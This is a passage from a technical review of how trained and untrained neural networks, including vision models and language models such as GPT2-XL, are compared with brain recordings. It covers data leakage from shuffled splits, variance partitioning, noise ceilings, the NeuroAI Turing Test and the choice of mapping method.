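The correlations for untrained networks are based on universality measured among the untrained networks themselves. These networks matched each other about as well as trained networks did, so architecture and images create a common structure, but it differs from the one trained networks share. When scored against the 162 models, untrained networks reached only 0.047, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for a representation made from raw pixels.

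Among the trained networks, those with more universal dimensions also predicted macaque IT better. The untrained networks showed no such relationship (a correlation of 0.06). This doesn't contradict Chen and Bonner's correlation of 0.84, because they compared individual components within copies of one architecture, whereas the 0.06 comes from comparing the averages of different architectures.

The researchers also tested the networks on human judgements, in which people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. They predicted these choices from the similarities between each network's 50-dimensional descriptions, without fitting anything to the judgements. This time the result was different, and untrained architectures with more universal dimensions predicted the choices better. The correlation of 0.67 is nearly as high as the one for trained networks, and the researchers take it as a sign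 that architecture and image statistics may contribute to shared dimensions that predict behaviour. The contribution seems small, though, because untrained networks were right on average only 1.9 percentage points more often than chance, compared with 10.5 points for trained networks.

In the study of 162 models, random networks had an IT correlation of 0.162, against 0.355 for trained networks, a much larger gap than Kazemian and colleagues found. Differences in method probably explain much of this. Kazemian and colleagues looked for designs that work well with random weights and gave the regression very many features. The study of 162 models used standard architectures, including transformers, and allowed the regression only 50 dimensions per network. A weak feature of a random network could therefore help predict the brain in Kazemian and colleagues' analysis but be missing from those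 50 dimensions.

### Rats and an untrained network

Behaviour can provide a harder test than photographs, because experimenters can change the stimuli so that simple features no longer suffice. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan, 2025) compared VGG-16 with rats that had learned to tell two objects apart, one of them a three-lobed "tripod". The rats saw the objects at various sizes and angles, and were less accurate the more the views differed from those they had trained on.

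Muratore and colleagues blurred the images and added noise to match a rat's eyesight, and shifted and tilted them to imitate its head movements. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer of the network to tell the objects apart, and correlated its accuracy on each view with the rats' accuracy. In the middle layers of the trained network, the correlation was about 0.8. The untrained network reached the same value, but only in its deepest convolutional layers. Other manipulations separated the two networks:

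| Test | Rats | Trained VGG-16 | Untrained VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of size and angle | Accuracy falls gradually | Same pattern, in middle layers | Same pattern, in the deepest convolutional layers |
| Objects behind a mask with random holes | Slightly less accurate | Matches the rats in the final layers | Never matches the rats |
| Altered tripods, shown whole and as outlines | Same answer to both for almost 70% of shapes | Similar to the rats in the final layer | Consistency near chance |

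The masks also showed which parts of the tripod the rats and the networks relied on. The rats used the tips of the lobes, while the untrained network used their bases, even though its accuracy had the same pattern as the rats' when the objects changed only in size and angle. The trained network wasn't much like the rats either, since it relied mostly on the edges of the lobes.

Muratore and colleagues conclude that an untrained convolutional network "cannot be taken as a null model" for rat vision. They propose instead an untrained multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Their version had as many layers and adjustable weights as VGG-16 but could not match the rats even for changes of size and angle. A long series of random projections was therefore not enough, and the untrained VGG-16 must have succeeded because of its local filters and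 pooling.

### Is the test too easy?

A high score for an untrained network may mean that the test is too easy. A regression may succeed by using brightness, contrast and coarse layout if it has enough features and the training and test sets contain similar photographs. Alternatively, the score may reflect a real similarity between convolutional networks and brains. Both analyse an image locally, repeat similar operations across it and combine the results, so they may share some structure before either has learned anything.

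Other random networks fail this test, which shows that regression can't extract a brain-like code from just any large set of features. If it could, widening should have helped the fully connected networks and transformers about as much as the convolutional ones. The rat experiment supports the same conclusion, but the perceptron lacks both local filters and pooling, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

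A test can distinguish between architectures and still be too easy to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Untrained networks mostly did worse than trained ones when the test became stricter. They nearly matched trained networks when the regression had many features, did much worse with 50 dimensions, and were barely above chance at predicting human judgements without fitting. If architecture contributes to the match, its effect should persist under at least some of these changes. The clearest case where it did is the rats' tolerance of changes in size and angle.

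An experimenter could test the role of architecture more directly by scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way before showing them to the network, then comparing the network's responses with brain responses to the original images. Scrambling leaves the pixel distances between images unchanged, so a fully connected random network would score the same on average. A convolutional network would lose the neighbourhoods that its filters depend on. Any part of its score that remained after scrambling could not come from local processing.

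*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that infants' brain responses already distinguish categories of objects at two months. This fits the idea that some of the structure is there from the start, but the infants had also had two months of visual experience, which is a lot of training.

### What an untrained baseline controls for

An untrained network has the same number of units as its trained counterpart, and the analyst can test both with the same images, brain data and regression. If the trained network then scores higher, the difference must come from something that training changed. An untrained network is therefore a good null model for the claim that learning made a network more brain-like.

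An untrained network is a poor null model for the claim that a network resembles the brain at all. A null model must lack the relation being tested, and the six colours show that a random layer can have it. Subtracting the untrained score would therefore remove real similarity along with whatever the fitting produced. Random noise, raw pixels and an untrained perceptron are useful additional baselines because they show what score is possible without an image, without a network and without local processing, respectively.

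Beating the untrained baseline doesn't prove that a network has learned the brain's features either. Dujmović and colleagues trained networks to rely on a small patch that the monkeys never saw, and these networks matched monkey IT about as well as normal networks did. They would probably have beaten an untrained network by a similar margin. Training can also change how many dimensions a network uses, which may by itself affect the regression score. Exchanging variances between trained and untrained networks, as Canatar and colleagues did, is one way to check this. Their results for IT suggested that the dimensions themselves had become better aligned with the brain.

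The size of the trained network's lead also depends on which random network it is compared with. One of Kazemian and colleagues' wide convolutional networks is harder to beat than a narrow network without pooling. To show the value of learning, a researcher should therefore look for the best random network, just as they would tune the trained one.

The random layer with the colour circle is an awkward case for structuralists about sensory qualities, because few people would say it experiences colour. One reply is that Paßler and Doerig require later stages to exploit the structure, and nothing reads out the circle. Another is that the layer has only a simplified version of colour space. Its six colours are evenly spaced, and equal angles between inputs always give equal similarities, so it cannot reproduce the uneven spacing that people perceive unless the input already has it. That uneven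 spacing is therefore a better place than the circle itself to look for structure that the brain has added.

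## Language models and brain recordings of language

Neuroscientists also use linear encoding models to study language. In the best-known of these studies, a language model predicted nearly all the explainable variance in some brain recordings of people reading, and it did surprisingly well even before it was trained. Later re-analyses traced much of both results to how the study split its data between fitting and testing, and to simple features such as sentence length.

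### Forty-three models and three sets of recordings

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, gave 43 language models the texts that people had read or heard during brain recordings. They then used linear regression to predict the recorded responses from the models' internal activity. All the recordings came from the language network, a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words.

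| | Passages | Sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | fMRI, 10 people reading | Electrodes on the brain, 5 people reading | fMRI, 5 people listening |
| Material | 168 passages of 3 or 4 sentences | 52 sentences of 8 words | 8 stories |
| Samples | 384 and 243 sentences, in two experiments | 416 words | 1,317 scans, one every 2 seconds |
| Noise ceiling (correlation) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
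| Score of GPT2-XL, as a share of the ceiling | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | 32% |

GPT2-XL, the best model overall, is a 48-layer transformer that learned to predict the next word of a text. Models that were better at this task also tended to predict brain recordings better (r = 0.44). Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

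GPT2-XL with random weights averaged about 51% of the ceiling. Across the models, untrained scores correlated with trained ones at 0.74, which suggested that architecture contributes a lot to the match. Schrimpf and colleagues also tested random word vectors with as many dimensions as GPT2-XL. These scored below 15% on average, so having many features was not enough to explain the match. They also compared dissimilarity matrices, which requires no fitting, and the results for untrained models agreed with the regression scores.

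### Leakage between neighbouring sentences

GPT2-XL has 1,600 features per layer, more than the number of samples in any of the three datasets. A regression without a penalty can therefore fit the training data exactly, as it could with the eight single-hue neurons, so the evidence depends entirely on the held-out data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the three datasets, focusing on the choice of held-out data. The original study used shuffled splits, which assign samples to the training and test sets at random, so one sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the sentences before and after it were in the training set.

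This is a problem because brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose that a voxel's signal drifts with a reader's alertness and takes these invented values:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Passage B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Passage C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A shuffled split might hold out the second sentence of A, the third of B and the second of C. Without knowing anything about the text, we can predict each value as the average of its two neighbours in the same passage. This gives 2, 5.5 and 3, while the true values are 2, 6 and 3, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. Predicting the average of the nine training values every time would give a total of 8.81, so the neighbour rule explains 97% of the variance.

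A contiguous split holds out all of passage C. Its sentences then have no neighbours from the same passage in the training data, so the best we can do is predict the training average, 4, for all of them, and the rule no longer explains anything.

A regression can learn the neighbour rule by itself, because its predictions depend on how much a new stimulus's features overlap with those of the training stimuli. If neighbouring sentences have similar features, the prediction for a held-out sentence will depend heavily on its neighbours' responses. Language models produce such features, because the sentences of a passage share a topic and the analysts feed in the earlier sentences as context. An untrained network produces them too, since random weights largely preserve the similarities in its input. The random word vectors ignored context and so carried much less information about which passage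 a sentence came from, which made them a good control for the number of features but not for leakage.

### Features that contain only time

Feghhi and colleagues measured the leak using features with no linguistic content. They gave every sample its own feature, equal to 1 for that sample and 0 for all others, then blurred the features over time within each passage, sentence or story. Only nearby samples from the same passage therefore have overlapping features, so the features cannot predict anything with contiguous splits.

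With shuffled splits, they outperformed GPT2-XL on the passages and the stories, and did about 92% as well on the sentences. On the stories, they explained 103.6 times as much variance, mainly because GPT2-XL explained almost none. The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL looked most brain-like. For the passages, the early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

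Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the re-analysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. An earlier version circulated in 2025 as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. With contiguous splits, models that were better at predicting the next word no longer predicted brain recordings significantly better on any of the three datasets, once the comparison excluded simple word vectors, which do badly at both tasks. GPT-style transformers, which use only the preceding words, also no longer consistently outperformed transformers that use the words on both sides.

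Comparing dissimilarity matrices doesn't avoid this problem. In the drifting voxel, two values from the same passage differ by 1.3 on average, and two from different passages differ by 2.4. A network that represents sentences from the same passage as similar will partly match this pattern without any fitting. Since this method has no test set that could be chosen more carefully, an analyst would have to compare only pairs of sentences from different passages. This matters to a structuralist because two brain states may be similar only because they occurred close together in time.

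### Variance partitioning

Contiguous splits remove the leak, but they don't remove some uninteresting signals. If the voxel had risen from 1 to 4 in every passage, a model fitted to A and B using the sentence's position would predict C perfectly. In real fMRI recordings, Hadidi and colleagues found that the signal changes in a regular way at the beginning of each story, as Antonello and colleagues had found in other data.

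Variance partitioning measures how much of a language model's success overlaps with that of simpler features. The analyst fits three regressions, one with the simple features, one with the language model and one with both, and calculates

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}} ,$$

where R² is the share of variance explained in held-out data. Suppose that the language model explains 3.0% of the variance, the simple features 2.5% and both together 3.3%. The language model then adds 0.8 points to the simple features, or 27% of its own 3.0, and Ω is 73%. If the two explained entirely separate variance, they would reach 5.5% together and Ω would be 0. The percentages in this example are realistic, since GPT2-XL explained only a little over 3% of the variance in the passage data.

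The joint regression needs a separate penalty for each feature set. With a single penalty, it could underweight one or two simple features relative to the language model's 1,600, which would make the language model's contribution look larger than it is.

The simple features in the re-analysis were mainly position and word rate (the number of words in a sentence or scan). For the passages, Hadidi and colleagues added GloVe, which assigns each word the same vector in every context.

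| GPT2-XL's explained variance that simpler features also explain | Passages | Sentences | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, shuffled splits: features that contain only time | Over 80% | Over 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Untrained, contiguous splits: position and word rate | Over 98% | Over 98% | Over 98% |
| Trained, contiguous splits: simple features | Over 85%, including GloVe | Over 80% | Nearly 100% |
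| Places where trained GPT2-XL adds significantly to the simple features | 3.4% of voxels | 4.7% of electrodes | None |

The figures for the stories are the least reliable, because Ω is unstable when the language model explains almost nothing.

Feghhi and colleagues had already found that sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance that untrained GPT2-XL explained in the two passage experiments. They also explained why a random network contains this information. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector to each word according to its position, and even a random vector marks the position if it is the same every time. The activation function leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values near zero, so its average output is positive, about 0.28 if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The sum over a sentence is then about 1.7 for six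 words and 3.4 for twelve, which lets a regression recover the length.

Together, sentence length and position accounted for 39% of the variance that trained GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 61% in the other. Adding fixed word vectors raised these shares to 81% and 90%, and adding word senses and sentence structure raised them to 90% and 98%. Fixed word vectors contain much information about meaning, so much of the trained model's success may well be linguistic. But these data provide little evidence that this success depends on how the model combines words in context. The passages are also poorly suited to separating such features. Position and word rate accounted for about 55% of the variance that GloVe explained and over 80% of what a model of syntax explained.

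Variance partitioning does not show why two sets of features overlap. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, which the team that collected the data attributed to the reader building up the meaning of the sentence. Word position predicts the rise equally well. This uncertainty matters for the trained model, which might be tracking meaning, but much less for the claim about architecture. If counting words is enough to obtain the untrained model's score, that score is no evidence that an untrained transformer processes language as the brain does.

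### Untrained networks after the re-analysis

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, drew almost the opposite conclusion. They built a small untrained network from the parts of a transformer that best predicted the three datasets. The most important part was attention, which mixes information from different words. Across five datasets, the network's predictions correlated with brain responses at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.25 for the best trained model in the comparison. When they repeated the tests with sentence length and position on the passage data, these features predicted much less of the variance than their models did.

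However, Hadidi and colleagues list this study among those that used shuffled splits. Shuffled splits favour the network in a comparison with length and position, because its activity can reveal which passage a sentence came from, while the same lengths and positions recur in every passage. Two of the five datasets were not used in the design. The small network did best on one of them, a chapter of a Harry Potter book, but on the other, a set of 1,000 separate sentences, it scored 0.19 and the trained models scored 0.29 to 0.37. Separate sentences have no passage for a shuffled split to divide, so we would expect this drop if leakage had helped the network elsewhere, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

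In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) held out entire topics and stories. On the passage data, this halved the trained models' scores and reduced the untrained models' scores even more. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. Holding out topics doesn't remove length and position, so these could explain the untrained models' remaining scores, as they did for untrained GPT2-XL in the re-analysis. Consistent with this, untrained networks did better when they combined several words and when they added a fixed vector for each position.

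Another result suggests that length and position don't fully explain the scores. Averaged over all the datasets, untrained models that received the real text scored higher than trained models that received random sequences of words and word fragments. If the random sequences were as long as the real sentences, as in the 2024 study, both groups of models would have had information about length and position. But the extra information in the real text might be simple. In the 2024 study, untrained networks did better when the software that prepared the text split rare words into several pieces, which gives the network information about word frequency.

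Centred kernel alignment did poorly on the same control, giving similar scores for real and random text. It even gave higher scores to untrained models than to trained ones. Linear regression separated real from random text more clearly than RSA did.

The 2025 study gives better evidence that learning explains brain scores than that architecture does. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested eight models at 34 points in their training. Brain scores barely changed until the models had processed about 128 million words and word fragments, rose steeply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off, though training continued to 300 billion. The rise followed the models' progress on grammar tests more closely than their progress in world knowledge and reasoning. Each model kept the same architecture throughout, so architecture alone cannot explain the rise.

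### Larger datasets and results from 2026

The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, in *Open reviews* (2025), agreed that shuffled splits had undermined the original results but warned against dismissing the whole field. The three datasets are small and unusual, and most other studies had already held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories. Studies with about 100 participants, or with hours of recordings from each person, had found that models that are better at predicting the next word also tend to be better at predicting brain recordings. In their published version, Hadidi and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to the three datasets they analysed. They report that only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets had shuffled its splits.

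Nastase also found a small data leak in the re-analysis. In the preprint, Hadidi and colleagues had standardised the features using all the data, including the test set. In the published version, they used only the training data. Nastase also asked whether slow scanner drift might explain the success of the time-only features. They replied that slow drifts had already been removed from the data, but they did not test other ways of processing the recordings.

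A later study, Parra's *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2026), still finds correlations between models and brains after reducing the number of dimensions, but only for models trained on human language. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) offers a reason why such correlations are hard to interpret. Vision researchers already knew the order of processing stages in the visual system and could check whether a network's layers matched it. The stages of language processing are much less clear, so there is no agreed standard for a successful match.

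*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes models that researchers deliberately trained to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models did worse than comparable brain-aligned models on a collection of more than 200 language tasks. This suggests that some of the features that predict brain activity are useful for understanding language, which position and word rate alone would hardly explain. But the researchers changed only the models, so the experiment cannot show that people use the same features when they read.

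## Noise ceilings and maps between brains

GPT2-XL reached almost 100% of the noise ceiling on two sets of language recordings, but simple features also accounted for much of what it predicted. Such scores depend on how researchers set the ceiling, which they often do by using one brain to predict another. If one monkey's neurons predict another monkey's only moderately well, it seems unfair to expect more of an artificial network. Comparing brains can also determine which class of maps to allow, because a network that resembles a brain should not need a more flexible map to predict it than another brain would.

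### Upper and lower bounds for RSA

The noise ceiling for RSA is the average correlation between people's dissimilarity matrices and the matrix of the true model. Nobody knows the true model, so Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, estimate upper and lower bounds on the ceiling.

For the upper bound, the analyst rescales every person's matrix to the same mean and spread, averages the matrices, and correlates each person's matrix with this average. No other matrix can have a higher average correlation with the individual matrices. The bound is too high because the average includes each person's own noise. For the lower bound, the analyst correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. This leaves out the person's own noise, but an average over a few people is still noisy, so the bound is too low.

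Suppose that people's matrices reflect one true structure plus independent noise, and that any two people's matrices correlate at r. The true model then correlates with each person at √r. With n people, the bounds are

$$\text{lower} = r\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{1+(n-2)r}}, \qquad \text{upper} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}} .$$

If r is 0.25, the true ceiling is 0.50. The last column shows how a wrong model that correlates at 0.35 with each person would look:

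| People | Lower bound | Upper bound | Share of the lower bound that the wrong model reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 99% |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 75% |

The wrong model actually reaches 70% of the true ceiling. With four people it seems almost perfect, but only because the lower bound is so far below that ceiling. The upper bound can mislead in the other direction, since it would be 0.50 even if the four people's matrices were pure noise.

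*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports both bounds of the noise ceiling, while *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* uses only the lower one. Fitting and testing a model on the same people and stimuli is unsafe with either bound, so Schütt and colleagues fit adjustable models on some people and stimuli and test them on others.

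### Agreement across repeats and across people

Repeating an experiment with the same person gives a higher noise ceiling than comparing two people, because the repetitions also reproduce structure peculiar to that person. Suppose that 40% of the variance in a person's responses comes from structure that everyone shares, 20% from structure peculiar to that person, and 40% from noise. Two repetitions with the same person then correlate at 0.6, while recordings from two people correlate at 0.4. A perfect model of this person would correlate with their data at √0.6, or 0.77, which is the individual ceiling. A perfect model of what people share would correlate at √0.4, or 0.63, which is the shared ceiling and 82% of the individual one.

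The appropriate ceiling depends on the question. We can't expect a general model of human vision to predict one person's peculiarities. But Fink and colleagues hold that people with different colour spaces have different colour experiences. A structuralist testing this claim is interested in the individual 20%, which a ceiling based on other people counts as noise.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, recommend reporting both the repeat ceiling and the similarity between brains. They complain that researchers often report the similarity between brains only in a supplement and present the whole gap between a model's score and the repeat ceiling as room for better models. On a standard set of monkey recordings, current networks score closer to the similarity between brains than readers of such reports would think.

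### Reaching the ceiling with the wrong model

A model that reaches the noise ceiling has explained everything that can be tested with the data, which may be very little. Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment if the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1.

One of their simulations shows how a wrong model can reach the noise ceiling. They generated noisy data for 12 simulated people from a known similarity structure for 92 images. The candidate models included the true structure and simpler categorical models, which assign the same dissimilarity to many pairs of images. With Spearman's rank correlation, two categorical models scored significantly higher than the true one, and all three fell within the ceiling range. With Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation that gives no credit for ties, the true model scored highest and was the only one to reach the ceiling. The networks that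 Dujmović and colleagues trained to rely on a single pixel also came close to a ceiling, but without this advantage from ties.

New stimuli can reveal differences between models that score the same on ordinary photographs. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading networks that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Their performance differed when researchers used them to design images intended to control the firing of neurons and showed those images to monkeys.

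### Ninety per cent of a mouse

Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, used comparisons between animals to choose the map and the ceiling. Their data came from recordings of six visual areas in mice shown 118 natural images 50 times each. For each type of map, they fitted one mouse's responses to another's on half the images and tested the fit on the other half. They call the result inter-animal consistency.

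One-to-one matching tended to do worst, ridge regression did better, and partial least squares regression did best. Nayebi and colleagues therefore used partial least squares to compare networks with mice. This method predicts each target neuron from a few weighted sums of the source neurons, chosen because they vary with the target.

The comparison between animals also exposed a problem in the data. In one area, a set of microscope recordings gave very different consistencies under RSA and under the fitted maps. The microscope's field of view had crossed the border between visual cortex and the cortex for touch, so the researchers excluded those recordings.

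The best network reached 90% of the inter-animal consistency. VGG16, the usual model in earlier mouse studies and originally a model of primate vision, reached 56%. The raw scores imply a ceiling of about 46%, from which we can calculate the other shares in the table:

| Network | Training | Image width in pixels | Raw score | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Naming objects | 224 | 26.0% | 56% |
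| Small network with four layers | None | 64 | 32.8% | 71% |
| VGG16 | Naming objects | 64 | 33.2% | 72% |
| AlexNet | Naming objects | 64 | 37.3% | 81% |
| AlexNet | Telling individual images apart, without labels | 64 | 41.3% | 90% |

Almost half of the improvement from 56% to 90% came from giving VGG16 coarser images, which suit a mouse's poor eyesight. An untrained network reached 71% of the ceiling, well above the original VGG16, so a score that high doesn't require any learning. Dividing every score by the same 46% ceiling doesn't change the order of the networks. Nayebi and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with RSA, so their conclusion that a shallow network trained without labels fits mice best doesn't depend on the flexible map.

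The figure of 90% is less secure. Nayebi and colleagues extrapolated the inter-animal consistency to larger numbers of neurons and found that it approached 1. The present ceiling is therefore low mainly because the experimenters recorded few neurons, not because mice differ. With more neurons, one mouse would predict another better, but the network's score would probably rise much less, since the regression already has access to all of the network's units. If the ceiling rose to 100% and the best network still scored 41%, it would reach 41% of the ceiling instead of 90%.

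### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues propose a general standard for such comparisons, the NeuroAI Turing Test. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. To pass the NeuroAI version, its internal activity must also be at least as similar to a brain's as one brain's activity is to another's.

The researcher chooses a measure of dissimilarity, calculates it between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal, and compares the two sets of values with a statistical test. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger. The standard does not specify which measure to use, so the same network could pass with a flexible map and fail with a strict one. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest map class that suits the scientific question.

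Brains and networks must also receive equal treatment for noise. Another animal's responses are noisy, while a network's activity usually isn't. The recommended correction is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{raw correlation}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of the predictions} \times \text{reliability of the target}}} .$$

Suppose that with unlimited repetitions, one monkey's neurons would predict another's with a correlation of 0.8, and a network would predict them with a correlation of 0.6. If the first monkey's predictions and the target neurons' responses each have a reliability of 0.5, the raw correlation between the monkeys is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40. The network's predictions have no noise of their own if we ignore errors in fitting the map, so its raw correlation is 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.42. Without a correction for noise, the network would seem to resemble a monkey more closely than another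 monkey does.

The correction removes noise between repetitions, but it can't make up for having too few neurons or animals. Monkey experiments often involve only two or three animals. Three animals give three distances between animals and three distances to the model. Even if every model distance is larger than every distance between animals, a rank-sum test gives a p-value of at least 1 in 20, so it cannot reject any model at the usual 5% level. The decision would depend entirely on whether the researcher considers the model's distances systematically larger.

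Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the test can be too lenient when data are limited. They regard this as a fault of the datasets and suggest measuring how the consistency between animals changes with more neurons, images and repetitions. They also point out that a model can legitimately exceed the similarity between brains, because a model that resembles an average brain may be closer to each individual than the individuals are to each other.

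According to Feather and colleagues, models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals in monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT) and in mouse visual cortex, but fall well short in hearing, language and physical prediction. Where models pass, the researchers call for harder tests on new stimuli rather than declaring success.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Regression from brain responses to network units can reveal network features that the brain lacks. Suppose that a brain area represents only shape and texture, and that a network has one unit for each of these and eight units for unrelated features. The area can then predict only two of the ten units, so its average score across all ten is 20%.

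In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used regression to predict the responses of macaque IT neurons from the units of artificial networks, and the units from the neurons. The stimuli were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against various backgrounds, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other artistic versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. The units that IT could predict were also better at predicting human behaviour, which suggests that the difference between units shared with IT and unshared units matters for recognition.

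A low reverse score could mean that the experimenters recorded too few neurons. A linear map from 168 recording sites can produce predictions that vary along at most 168 dimensions, even if the network's activity varies along more. As their main control, Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's and found that these maps were symmetric. Symmetry alone would not show that they recorded enough neurons, because two equally poor samples would also predict each other equally poorly. If the maps between monkeys are also accurate, then the recorded neurons cover most of what a typical IT neuron responds to. Another control would be to use the same procedure on two copies of one network, predicting the second from a small, noisy sample of the first.

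The reverse score also depends on how many units carry each feature. If the eight extra units in the example were copies of the shape unit, the score would be 100% instead of 20%, even though both networks would predict the brain well.

Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that training can change the reverse score. Without using neural data, they trained a network to recognise two distorted versions of an image as the same, and added a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance fell from one principal component to the next. When the variance fell more steeply, the reverse score for 168 sites in macaque IT rose from 12% to 29%, while the forward score went down. The harmonic mean of the two scores rose from about 20% to 31%.

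This does not show that the network became more like IT, because its effective dimensionality also fell, which left the neurons less to predict. At the extreme, a network whose units all follow a single feature of IT would have a perfect reverse score but predict most neurons badly. Among the fifth of units that IT predicted best, the steepest networks reversed the asymmetry, scoring 45% for prediction from the brain and 37% for prediction of the brain. Both scores are needed, and a small difference between them does not by itself mean a better match.

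### What stricter maps forbid

Researchers can also limit the forward map, for example to a rotation, which preserves the relative sizes of distances. Analysts often also allow one overall change of scale. *Model-Brain Mapping Methods* (Kazemian, 2025) lists this rotation-only map, known as a Procrustes fit, among the standard options.

Soft matching extends one-to-one matching to populations of different sizes. That is useful for brains, because the number of neurons in the cortex can differ by a factor of two between people. Each source unit has an equal amount of weight to distribute, and each target unit receives an equal amount. The method looks for the distribution with the highest average correlation. Suppose that the source has two units and the target three, with these correlations:

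| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Source B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each source unit has a weight of 1/2, and each target must receive 1/3. The best solution assigns all of target 1 and half of target 2 to A, and the rest to B, for a score of 0.72. If A could be fully assigned to both of the targets it matches well, the score would be 0.80. Soft matching therefore prevents a mapping from relying too heavily on a few useful units. It also cannot subtract one unit from another.

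Sparse regression adds a penalty that drives most weights to zero, so each prediction uses only a few units. Some versions also require positive weights, which again rules out subtraction.

These restrictions can't simply be ranked by strictness. Suppose a system has a shape unit and a texture unit that vary independently and equally. A rotated copy has one unit that responds to shape plus texture and another that responds to shape minus texture. A stretched copy has the original two units, but texture is three times as strong.

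| Map class | Match with the turned copy | Match with the stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation with one overall scale | Perfect | Imperfect |
| Sparse positive weights | Perfect for the sum, 0.71 for the difference | Perfect |
| Soft matching | 0.71 | Perfect |
| Linear regression | Perfect | Perfect |

According to structuralism about sensory qualities, the turned copy has exactly the right similarity structure, because all its distances keep their proportions, and the stretched copy doesn't. Soft matching instead scores the stretched copy higher. It is a good test of whether two systems have the same kinds of unit, but not of whether they have the same quality space. A strict map is useful for testing a claim only if it rules out the differences that matter to that claim.

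### How the rankings changed

Thobani and colleagues propose choosing the map class by comparing animals' brains. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Either animal in a pair can be the source or the target, so a model must also be mapped in both directions.

Of the candidate classes of maps tested on mice and on human fMRI data, soft matching predicted other individuals worst in both species. In people, sparse regression did worse than ridge regression, whether or not the weights had to be positive. Ridge regression also distinguished brain areas better than these stricter maps, which again missed similarities between corresponding areas.

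The choice of map affected which networks looked alike. Topographic networks are trained with a spatial constraint that encourages units with similar responses to lie near each other on a simulated sheet of cortex. In earlier work, linear regression from network to brain barely distinguished these networks from ordinary ones, while one-to-one matching favoured a topographic network with a moderate constraint. Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression from brain to network also favoured moderately constrained networks, and separated the candidates much more clearly than soft matching did.

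The same happened with two convolutional networks and two networks that use transformers. Earlier researchers had found that soft matching could separate networks that scored about the same under linear regression, and ridge regression in both directions separated them even more clearly. The mouse data were less decisive. Strict maps separated networks better when mapping from model to brain, and flexible maps separated them better from brain to model. Averaged over both directions, all the maps separated networks about equally well.

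Unit matching and reverse regression impose different restrictions, so their agreement on topographic networks is encouraging. But wider separation between scores alone is not evidence of accuracy, because a network's peculiarities or the limits of the recordings could also cause it.

### Matches that a strict map misses

A map fitted between two brains depends on which neurons the experimenters recorded. Nayebi and colleagues' mouse data include 442 V1 neurons from eight animals, or about 55 per animal. Suppose that V1 contained 100,000 neurons and that every neuron had an exact twin in every other mouse. If we recorded 55 neurons at random in each of two mice, we would expect to capture about 0.03 pairs of twins (55 × 55 / 100,000). One-to-one matching would therefore fail even between identical brains. Regression can do better because it can approximate a missing neuron by combining recorded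 ones.

The failure of strict maps in these data is thus weak evidence that brains differ neuron by neuron. But missing neurons cannot fully explain the failure, because soft matching also did badly between the artificial networks that Thobani and colleagues compared, where they could measure every unit they chose to study.

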